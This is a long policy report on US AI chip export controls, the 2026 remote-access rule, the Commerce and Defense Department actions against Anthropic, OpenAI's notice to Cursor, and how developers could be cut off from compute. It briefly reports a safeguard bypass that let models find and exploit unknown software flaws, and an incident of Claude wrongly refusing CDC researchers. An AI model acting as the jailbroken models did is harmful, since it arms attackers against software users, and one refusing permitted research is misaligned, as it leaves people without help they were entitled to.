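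Chinese demand therefore moved abroad. According to an article in National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, and some of those chips are suspected to have gone on to China illegally. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026) that Chinese firms dominated the region's market for rented computing power.

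A model that a Chinese company trains on rented chips in Malaysia is as useful to it as one trained in Beijing. The company can copy the finished weights home over the internet, and it keeps the model even if the chips' owner later ends the rental. There was still a reasonable case for leaving the rental market alone, because the chips stayed outside China, their owners could end a rental at any time, and the developers' money went to Nvidia's customers instead of Huawei.

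### The partial reopening of chip sales

While renting continued, the United States also changed its policy on sales. In April 2025 it began requiring licences even for the H20, a much weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to meet the 2023 limits, but in July it agreed to grant them. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which had presumed it would refuse licences for more powerful chips, said it would consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory, falls within both limits.

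Sellers had to meet several conditions, including independent testing of the chips and checks on the buyers. They could send China at most half as much of a product as they sold in the United States. Nvidia's newest chips remained under the presumption of denial.

By spring some exporters were unsure whether the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule also allowed them to sell to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. On 31 May 2026 the bureau said that it did not, and that the November 2023 requirement still applied. It added that, "until further notice", legitimate data centres did not have to stop using or servicing the chips they already had.

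### How the remote-access rule works

That notice came in November, though the bureau apparently did not write it. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the new rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen. WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

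The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips or servers to any foreign data centre that the supplier knows will give covered companies access to a large amount of computing power. A company is covered if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The limit is 12 million aggregate TPP, which is the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned. For the H100, the calculation is

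12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96,

so a data centre goes over the limit with its 758th chip. National Law Review worked out similar figures for other hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 B300 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

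This is a low limit for an AI developer. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice as much each year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. According to *中国依存"が裏目に出た東南アジアのAIデータセンター* in the Japanese magazine Toyo Keizai, an analyst at S&P Global Ratings said that 12 million TPP corresponds to about one megawatt of electrical capacity, so most data centres would come under the rule. That overstates the rule's reach a little, because only the capacity available to covered companies counts. A huge data centre would stay below the limit if it rented 500 H100s to Chinese customers and the rest to Europeans.

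The limit still allows serious work. DeepSeek reported that the full training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million hours of chip time on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. On 757 such chips, that would take about 3,683 hours, or roughly five months. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips and needed less than two months. A developer could repeat that training run today without anyone needing a licence, but the leading models of 2026 require far more computing power.

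An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several buildings, because the rule adds up capacity across data centres that share work as a single system, even if their only connection is digital. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies with several sites to consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest. A developer might rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. It would struggle to train one large model that way, but it could run finished models for its users on the separate clusters.

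### Checking the customer's customers

Suppose a Taiwanese company wants to sell 200 servers to a data centre in Japan. It has to identify the data centre's customers as well as the data centre itself. The bureau expects the seller to obtain the results of the data centre's own know-your-customer checks and be able to produce them. Those checks must establish whether anyone in China or another restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. The bureau wants to stop Chinese companies from getting around the rule with a spin-off or a new holding company.

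If the Japanese data centre refuses to answer, perhaps because its contracts promise confidentiality, the seller must presume that restricted customers will use the servers. It then needs a licence to proceed unless it resolves the doubt another way. This presumption removes the usual advantage of not asking. Under most export rules, a supplier is safer if it knows little about what happens after the sale, although it isn't allowed to deliberately ignore warning signs.

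A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that indirect use also counts towards the limit. If a Singaporean start-up rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for a Chinese carmaker, those chips count even though no Chinese company has rented anything. The data centre's operator so needs to know what its customers do with their results, and may have no good way of finding out.

The requirement also applies after the chips are delivered. A data centre that bought its chips for European customers needs a licence before it gives Chinese companies access above the limit, even if another company imported the chips. The bureau treats the change of use as a new transfer. It will consider these applications case by case, whereas it still presumes it will refuse applications to sell Nvidia's newest chips to Chinese companies.

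### Existing contracts, five countries and two gaps

Data centres that were already above the limit when the rule took effect have 90 days to obtain a licence, until 17 February 2027. New shipments have needed licences since 19 November, although some newspapers reported that the whole rule would start only in February. A data centre that carries on without a licence will "face future export restrictions". The bureau can't switch off chips in Johor, but it can stop the operator from buying Nvidia's next generation of chips, which the operator will want.

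The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them, because the bureau considers the risk of diversion to China unacceptably high there. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States don't need this licence if their suppliers send monthly reports, but they are still subject to the limit on Chinese customers. Commerce can add countries to the list, and it has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and stricter licensing of their own chip purchases.

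The rule exempts computing power for recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show a user. Chinese shopping and social media companies need many chips for these systems. The exemption covers only systems that solely rank, filter or suggest content, and the supplier must report the arrangement. The exemption will be hard to police because the same chips can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. The data centre's power use may not show the difference clearly, and the rule relies mainly on what customers and operators declare.

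The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips were never exported. A Chinese company that may no longer rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia without a licence could still try to rent them in Virginia. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* reports that analysts see this as one of several loopholes in a hurriedly drafted document. American providers might turn such customers away for political reasons, and the government can investigate a company in Virginia more easily than one in Johor. But if the purpose is to keep computing power from Chinese developers, the location of the chips should not matter.

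### Does the department have the authority?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. It does not clearly cover a service that one foreign company provides to another. The bureau argues that it is still regulating the chips, because a data centre "transfers" them when it starts using them for a prohibited purpose. This argument works reasonably well for new chips, because the seller can make future use a condition of sale. It is harder to apply to a data centre that bought its chips lawfully years ago and still uses them in the same way for the same Chinese customers. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition such data centres would break without a licence.

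The department's past conduct weakens its position. It had advised that computing services lay outside its regulations, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend the 2018 act to remote use of controlled technology. Its support for the bill suggests that the 2018 act did not already give it this power. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), but it had not become law when the bureau issued its rule. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

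The department also now holds that the 2023 rule already covered a data centre if Chinese companies used more than half of its computing power, and it has invited companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the department's statements about earlier arrangements "contestable", and National Law Review mocks the idea that the prohibition had existed all along. A company that followed the earlier advice would have a strong argument against a penalty. But the 2018 act exempts most export-control decisions from ordinary court review, so operators may not get a ruling before they have to choose between their Chinese customers and their chip supply.

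### What the controls have done to Chinese developers

The remote-access rule is too recent to have measurable effects on Chinese AI. The evidence concerns the earlier limits on chip sales, which developers could partly avoid by renting computing power.

Chinese companies appear to have much less computing power than their American competitors. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues compiled data on about 500 AI supercomputers and found in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of their combined performance and China about 15 percent. Their data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total AI supercomputer performance, and Chinese owners disclose little. They also counted machines by location, so a cluster in Malaysia used by a Chinese developer did not count as Chinese. The gap in usable computing power is probably smaller than these figures suggest, though still large.

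Chinese developers say they are short of chips and computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In its December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model knew less about the world than the best American ones because it had been trained with less computing power. The following month Justin Lin, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving existing customers used up most of his team's computing power, while American companies could devote far more to research. Companies can use such complaints to ask Beijing for support, but they gain little commercially by admitting that their products are worse.

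Smuggling has reduced the shortage by an uncertain amount. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to rely on court cases, sellers' advertisements and press reports. The trade has evidently continued. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia's B300 chips, which the company may not sell to China, recently turned up in a data centre that China Telecom was using.

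China's own factories can't yet fill the gap. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading AI chip in 2026, but each is considerably weaker than Nvidia's best. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in late 2025 that Huawei's output for the year would provide about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's, and that the share would fall as Nvidia improved its chips. McGuire worked on the controls in government and favours keeping them, but Huawei would still be far behind even if his estimate were several times too low.

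Some of Huawei's chips weren't made entirely in China either. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC unknowingly made more than two million processor parts for Huawei's AI chips after another company ordered them, according to a 2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The November rule therefore also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that the rule also exposes designers of advanced chips in some friendly countries, notably Israel, to immediate disruption unless the bureau has already approved them.

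Chinese models are nevertheless close behind the best American ones. The research group Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that they had trailed by seven months on average since 2023, and never by more than 14. The gap might have been smaller or have disappeared without the controls, so its size doesn't show that they failed. It also understates the effect of the chip shortage, because a developer that follows others can learn from their published research and their models' answers, and so needs less computing power to reach the same level. The shortage may do more damage after training, when a company has to run its model for millions of users.

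### How data centres and suppliers reacted

Suppliers had started to limit Chinese rentals before the rule appeared. Earlier in November, Nvidia told data centre operators that at least 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware. That fits the department's reading of the 2023 rule, under which the test is whether Chinese companies use more than half of a data centre. Meeting this requirement would not ensure compliance with the new rule, because 49 percent of a large data centre can be many times the limit of 12 million TPP.

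The Malaysian government cooperated with the United States. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts investment in the country's data centres since 2021 at nearly $100 billion, so Malaysia had a lot to lose from a dispute. On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed International, a Singapore company under investigation for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to China, and six related firms. Operators in Malaysia were then told, on the trade ministry's instructions, not to host or serve any of the seven, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). A property consultant in Johor told the newspaper that investors had not left but had become more selective.

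Operators with many American customers were calmer. The Business Times' *'Chilling effect'* reports that Keppel, a Singaporean operator, expected no significant effect, while Digital Realty said it would have to choose its customers more carefully. An analyst at Macquarie predicted a "slowdown, not a halt". American cloud companies may gain, because they don't need the new licence for the five countries. Analysts in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026) expect them to take a larger share of Malaysian capacity.

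These are predictions from the first two weeks, many of them from companies and brokers that want to reassure investors. The important evidence will come after 17 February, when data centres with Chinese tenants must have licences or risk losing future chip supplies. Some may drop the tenants, because an operator that expects to buy thousands of Nvidia chips next year has little reason to risk that order for one customer.

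### Delay or substitution

Supporters of the controls can point to Chinese developers' own statements that computing power limits how good their models are, how many experiments they can run and how many users they can serve. If that is right, taking some of it away must slow them down. Huawei's low output supports this argument, because a company that loses access to Nvidia's chips can't order the same amount of computing power in China. Closing the rental market should increase the effect, since renting was the largest legal way around the earlier controls.

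Opponents argue that the United States is giving up a market and creating a competitor. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in 2025 and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent. Nvidia wanted to sell more chips, but Chinese policy lends the argument some support. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged large companies from buying Nvidia's weaker chips, and in January 2026 customs officers at first held up the H200s that the United States had just agreed to license. The Chinese government probably would not have done this if it thought China could not do without American chips. Huawei's recovery in phones also showed that a Chinese company could, within three years, replace much of what it had lost.

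China was already trying to make its own chips before the controls, and set up a large state fund for the effort in 2014. But the controls have given Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have struggled to win. A developer that can rent Nvidia chips in Johor has little reason to rewrite its software for Huawei's. Once it can't rent them, it may have to, and the improvements it makes will help the next company to switch. The remote-access rule probably makes both sides' predictions more accurate, by worsening the shortage now and increasing demand for Chinese chips later.

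The disagreement is therefore partly about timing. If the next two or three years of AI development will decide a great deal, as many supporters of the controls believe, even a one-year delay may justify accepting a stronger Huawei in 2032. If AI's military and economic effects build up slowly over decades, the delay is worth less and the lost influence over China's supply matters more. The evidence so far supports the claim that the controls have slowed Chinese developers, but it does not support any precise estimate of the delay.

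### A denial based on nationality

The United States gave ZTE specific demands to meet, and the FATF gave South Africa an action plan. A Chinese AI developer has no equivalent way to regain access, because the controls are based on where it is headquartered. Changing how it trains models, whom it sells to or what safety tests it runs wouldn't restore its access.

In the deterrence model, *q* is the chance that compliance brings access back. Here the United States has asked the company for nothing, so *q* is effectively zero, and even an enormous loss gives the company no reason to behave differently. Its only useful response is to look for a substitute. The policy can still be rational if it is meant as a strategic embargo.

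A developer could try to move its headquarters to Singapore, but it would probably still count as Chinese under the ownership and control checks unless its founders sold their shares. The licence process is only slightly more promising. For rented computing power, the supplier or the data centre normally applies, so the developer depends on another company's willingness to deal with the American government on its behalf. The bureau considers applications case by case but has not said what a Chinese tenant could do to qualify for approval.

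When Chinese developers' access to chips has improved, as it did for the H20 in July 2025 and the H200 in January 2026, it was because the US government changed its policy, not because of anything the developers had done. A Chinese developer with excellent safety practices faces the same limit of 12 million TPP as one with none. The policy may change again just as suddenly, perhaps in exchange for rare earths.

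## American AI companies in 2026: access withdrawn by government and by suppliers

In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, switched off its two most advanced models worldwide after the US Commerce Department forbade it to let foreigners use them without a licence. The department withdrew the requirement 18 days later. By then Anthropic was already suing the Defense Department, which had barred contractors from using Claude in military work because Anthropic refused to allow two uses of it. In August OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told one of its customers, the coding company Cursor, that it would cut off access to its models in November, but the two companies eventually reached a deal.

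### The order on Mythos and Fable

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, which it had just released. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

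Anthropic said it had no feasible way to block only foreigners at short notice, so it shut both models off for everyone. An AI company may know a customer's email address, payment card and rough location, but none of these proves citizenship, and an American business customer may have foreign staff. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the shutdown on 13 June, so users had at most a day's warning. Users could still turn to Anthropic's earlier models or a competitor's, since the order named only those two.

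The government was concerned about hacking. According to press reports summarised by Mondaq, an American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Someone using this method could get the models to find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both accounts can be right if he named the risk without giving his evidence for it.

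If the bypass worked, there was good reason to act within days, because anyone who learned of it could use it at once. But the order also took the models away from people using them to find and fix flaws. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies.

### Why treating access as an export was new

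Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations also let the department tell an individual company that it needs a licence for particular items if there is an unacceptable risk that the items will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Officials can send this notice, known as an "is-informed letter", without first publishing a rule.

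Nobody had used these powers on an AI model before. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled some models' weights, but a customer who queries Fable 5 receives only answers, not the weights. The regulations define controlled technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify that item in his letter.

The department had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website, and the Remote Access Security Act had not become law. Yet under the June letter, an American company needed a licence to answer a foreigner's question on its own computers. The November rule on rented chips raises a similar problem, but it at least concerns hardware shipped abroad.

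According to Mondaq's analysis, the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for fearing foreign intelligence services. But the analysis describes the worldwide reach of Lutnick's letter as unprecedented, because the regulation is aimed at particular countries and users, while the letter applied equally to a hospital in Norway and a spy agency in Russia.

### How Anthropic regained permission

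Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, exempting a list of trusted organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the exemption included those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The exemption did not cover Fable 5. Mondaq says the 26 June letter came one week after the first, but the two letters are dated two weeks apart.

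A third letter, dated 30 June, removed the requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic could then restore them to all its customers.

The government got something in return. Ten days before the first letter, the president had issued an executive order inviting, but not requiring, AI companies to work with the government on releases of advanced models. By 26 June, according to Lutnick's letter, Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards and releases". Lutnick gave no details, so it is hard to know how much of this was a new concession. That same day, another AI developer said that, at the government's request, it was limiting its newest models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It may have planned this anyway, but it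 had just seen what could happen to a company that released a model without such an arrangement.

### The Defense Department's ultimatum

The earlier dispute was about how the military could use Claude. Defence and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department demanded that Anthropic drop its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what followed.

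Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to wage war autonomously, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. The department held that elected leaders and their appointees make military decisions, and that a supplier should not have a veto. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include the "any lawful use" term, so on paper the demand also applied to the department's other AI suppliers.

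On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, and Hegseth announced the designation.

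Reports give different dates for the designation because it happened in stages. Hegseth announced it on 27 February and made the formal determinations on 3 March under two separate statutes. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) says it received notice on 4 March but did not receive one of the determinations until 19 March. Anthropic was the first American company to receive such a designation, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

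### Could the ban have reached Anthropic's suppliers?

Anthropic did not need the Pentagon's systems to run its business, so losing the military as a customer did not cut it off from shared infrastructure. But Hegseth also announced that defence contractors could not do any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to the military. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent Anthropic much of its computing power, and all three sell cloud services to the Defense Department. Taken literally, the ban would have made them, and any chip supplier with a defence contract, choose between Anthropic and the Defense Department.

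This would have worked like a secondary sanction, enforced by the threat of losing government contracts. The formal designation was much narrower. It stops contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts, as MeriTalk explains, but does not stop a cloud company from renting chips to Anthropic. The California court called the wider ban a "secondary boycott" and held that Hegseth had no statutory authority for it.

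Anthropic's main suppliers evidently kept supplying it, since the company could hardly have gone public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion if it were losing its computing power. Anthropic had told the courts that the designation might cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. Those were forecasts made in litigation, and even the higher ones would be small compared with the company's value.

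### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two statutes send challenges to different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the first designation on 26 March and ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The official justification was a four-page memorandum written after the announcements. The government had since dropped its main technical argument, that Anthropic could access Claude after the military had installed it.

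Lin also doubted that officials really feared sabotage. Days before the announcement, Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security, and the department kept negotiating with the company afterwards. She left the department free to buy AI from another company.

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the second designation while reviewing it, reasoning that a company's financial losses mattered less than the military's control over AI during a war. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order. On 25 September the court upheld the designation 2–1.

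Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read this second statute as requiring only a reasonable finding of risk, not hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought it required malice. The rulings can therefore be reconciled on the statutes but not on the Constitution, because the Washington judges also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims.

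The majority relied partly on an incident in which Claude had refused to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. This is weak evidence about military use, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic fixed the problem. Anthropic's warning that a possible military operation would break its terms of use was a better reason. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the court gave weight to Anthropic's ability to train and update the model.

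The strongest case for the government is that if a commander relies on software and the supplier can withhold it or set conditions on its use, people may die when the two disagree, even if the supplier wishes the military no harm. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes roughly this argument. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, repeated it in November. "Who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?" he asked, in an interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development, which is much broader than the two restrictions described in the California ruling.

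Anthropic's lawyer answered at the May hearing that the department could stop buying Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). That would not quite be enough, because a contractor might build Claude into a weapon that the department later buys, but a contract term could forbid this without labelling the company a security risk. The department also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months and used its models in the war with Iran. Replacing software takes time, but both facts fit poorly with a claim that the risk was immediate.

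Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the department had decided first and found its reasons afterwards. They also warned that developers would avoid adding safeguards if doing so could get them designated (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, though Morse thought a rehearing likely (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The second designation remains in force, and Anthropic has kept its two restrictions.

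### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

Cursor is a programming tool that lets its users choose among AI models from several companies. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, agreed in June to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion and completed the purchase in August. SpaceX also owns xAI, which competes with OpenAI. On 28 August OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide future models, including Astra.

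OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says OpenAI could not trust SpaceX to respect its terms. OpenAI alleged that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought Twitter. Musk had also admitted in court that xAI trained its models on OpenAI's output. OpenAI's contract with Cursor let it cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership, and OpenAI gave the longest notice allowed, 76 days.

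OpenAI also had a commercial motive. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) points out that the decision would help OpenAI's own programming tool, Codex. Cursor's customers could still use many OpenAI models through their own OpenAI accounts. Cursor's chief executive said OpenAI served only 5 percent of the tool's customers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. He had reason to play down the loss, but Cursor already offered xAI's Grok as a substitute, and Anthropic promised to add computing power for Cursor's Claude users.

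OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. It let the date pass while the companies negotiated, and they had a deal by 3 December. Business Today's *OpenAI reverses course, keeps GPT 6 models on SpaceX owned Grok Build* reports that SpaceX's coding platform will get OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra, with stronger protections on how it uses the models and their output. Those terms address OpenAI's stated complaint, which suggests the complaint was more than a pretext for hurting a competitor. But the companies did not disclose the price, and money may have mattered as much.

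Anthropic had done something similar with less warning in June 2025, when it withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, another programming tool. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and Anthropic restored access after a different company bought Windsurf.

### Suspected copying by users linked to Alibaba

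OpenAI has also suspended users linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba because it suspected them of copying its models. The usual method, called distillation, is to ask another company's model a huge number of questions and train a new model on the answers. Musk himself has said that xAI did this with OpenAI's models.

In a separate complaint in June 2026, Anthropic told US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had used thousands of fake accounts to extract 28 million responses from Claude, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). This is Anthropic's allegation, not a court's finding.

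Suspending an account stops further copying through it, but the user keeps the answers already collected and can open new accounts under other names. Suspension therefore works better against a business that depends on continuous service, like Cursor, than against someone who only needs to collect data once. Innocent users also find a suspension hard to contest, because the provider cannot fully explain how it detected copying without showing others how to avoid detection.

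### Narrow cut-offs and late review

OpenAI could limit its notice to Cursor because Cursor was a known customer with its own contract. Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, so an order about foreigners led to a shutdown for everyone. A government that wants a narrow cut-off has to define it by something the provider can identify, such as a company's name or a billing country, or give the provider time to check who its customers are.

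Outside review of the June order came too late to affect it. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued to annul it, but the government withdrew the order before a court was likely to rule. In July Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not required to, according to S&P Global (2026). The Commerce Department could therefore send another company a similar letter without first settling whether access to a model is an export.

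Courts acted faster on the supply-chain designation, but Anthropic got only partial relief. It won its first suspension 17 days after suing, yet the other designation kept it out of defence work. Cursor had less legal protection than Anthropic had in either case, because OpenAI was using a right in their contract. European law would not have helped much, since its rules on switching cloud services protect customers who leave a provider but not customers whom a provider drops (The Next Web, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, 2026). Cursor did have 76 days' notice, which gave it time to negotiate before it lost anything except access to new models.

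## How an AI developer could be cut off from computing power

Cursor depended on OpenAI for models, and OpenAI and its competitors depend on other companies for the chips that train and run their models. Some developers rent chips, some buy them and many do both. They also need software, spare parts and electricity to keep the chips working. No government has yet cut a leading AI developer off from all of these, and some of the methods to do it exist only as designs.

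### What a developer can lose, and how fast

| The developer needs | Who can withdraw it | How soon it hurts | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | The compute provider, by its own decision or on a government's order | Within minutes | Models and data that it has stored elsewhere |
| New chips | Designers such as Nvidia, factories such as TSMC, and governments that license exports | Over months, as competitors expand | Its existing chips |
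| Chips it already owns | Nobody from a distance, though a government can seize them | On the day of the seizure | Copies of its models held elsewhere |
| Software updates | Nvidia and other suppliers | Over months, as flaws go unfixed | The versions it has installed |
| Repairs and spare parts | Makers of chips and servers | Gradually, as machines fail | The machines that still work |
| Electricity | The utility, the landlord or the local government | At once, or when backup generators run out of fuel | The chips, which it can move |

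A developer that rents its computing power is the easiest to cut off. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) rates suspending a customer's account as "highly feasible", because compute providers control both the machines and the software that manages them, and already revoke access routinely. The developer could turn to another provider, but few providers have tens of thousands of connected chips to spare. A government that has ordered one provider to stop serving the developer can also order the others to refuse it.

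A developer that owns its chips can keep using them, though it will slowly lose some to faults. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips and chip memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, about 9 percent of the chips would develop a fault in a year. Restarting fixes some faults, so fewer chips would be lost permanently, but a developer without spare parts would also lose machines to broken cables, fans and power supplies.

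Governments have restricted repairs before. The 2018 denial order against ZTE forbade anyone to service the company's American equipment. In December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that a bill before Congress would require foreign companies to get American permission to service restricted chipmaking tools.

Owning chips doesn't help much without a building and a power supply. In April 2026 the landlord of a Malaysian data centre ended its contract with Megaspeed, the Singapore company that the United States blacklisted in November, and reallocated 68.4 megawatts of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. That capacity could power almost 50,000 H100s, if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the servers and cooling. A tenant that loses its contract this way still has its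 chips but must find another site with a large enough grid connection, and such a connection can take years to build.

A developer keeps its finished models through all of these losses, as long as it has a copy outside the provider's reach. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, so it can run the whole model, though only for a limited number of users at a time. If the developer has published the model's weights, other companies can run it too. A cut-off can therefore shrink a developer's business and delay its next model, but it comes too late if the danger is a model that already exists.

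### Suspending a developer that rents

Heim and colleagues want compute providers to act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, much as banks do in anti-money-laundering efforts. Providers would secure their data centres, keep records of large customers, check what those customers are doing and, where necessary, restrict their access. Suppose a law required government approval for any training run above 10^26 operations, a reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order. A developer rents 40,000 H100s for 90 days and has no approval.

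The provider would already know who pays the bills and where people log in from. For a customer of this size, it could also investigate who ultimately owns the company, as banks do with risky clients. Very few companies rent this many chips, so the checks could be thorough without burdening ordinary customers.

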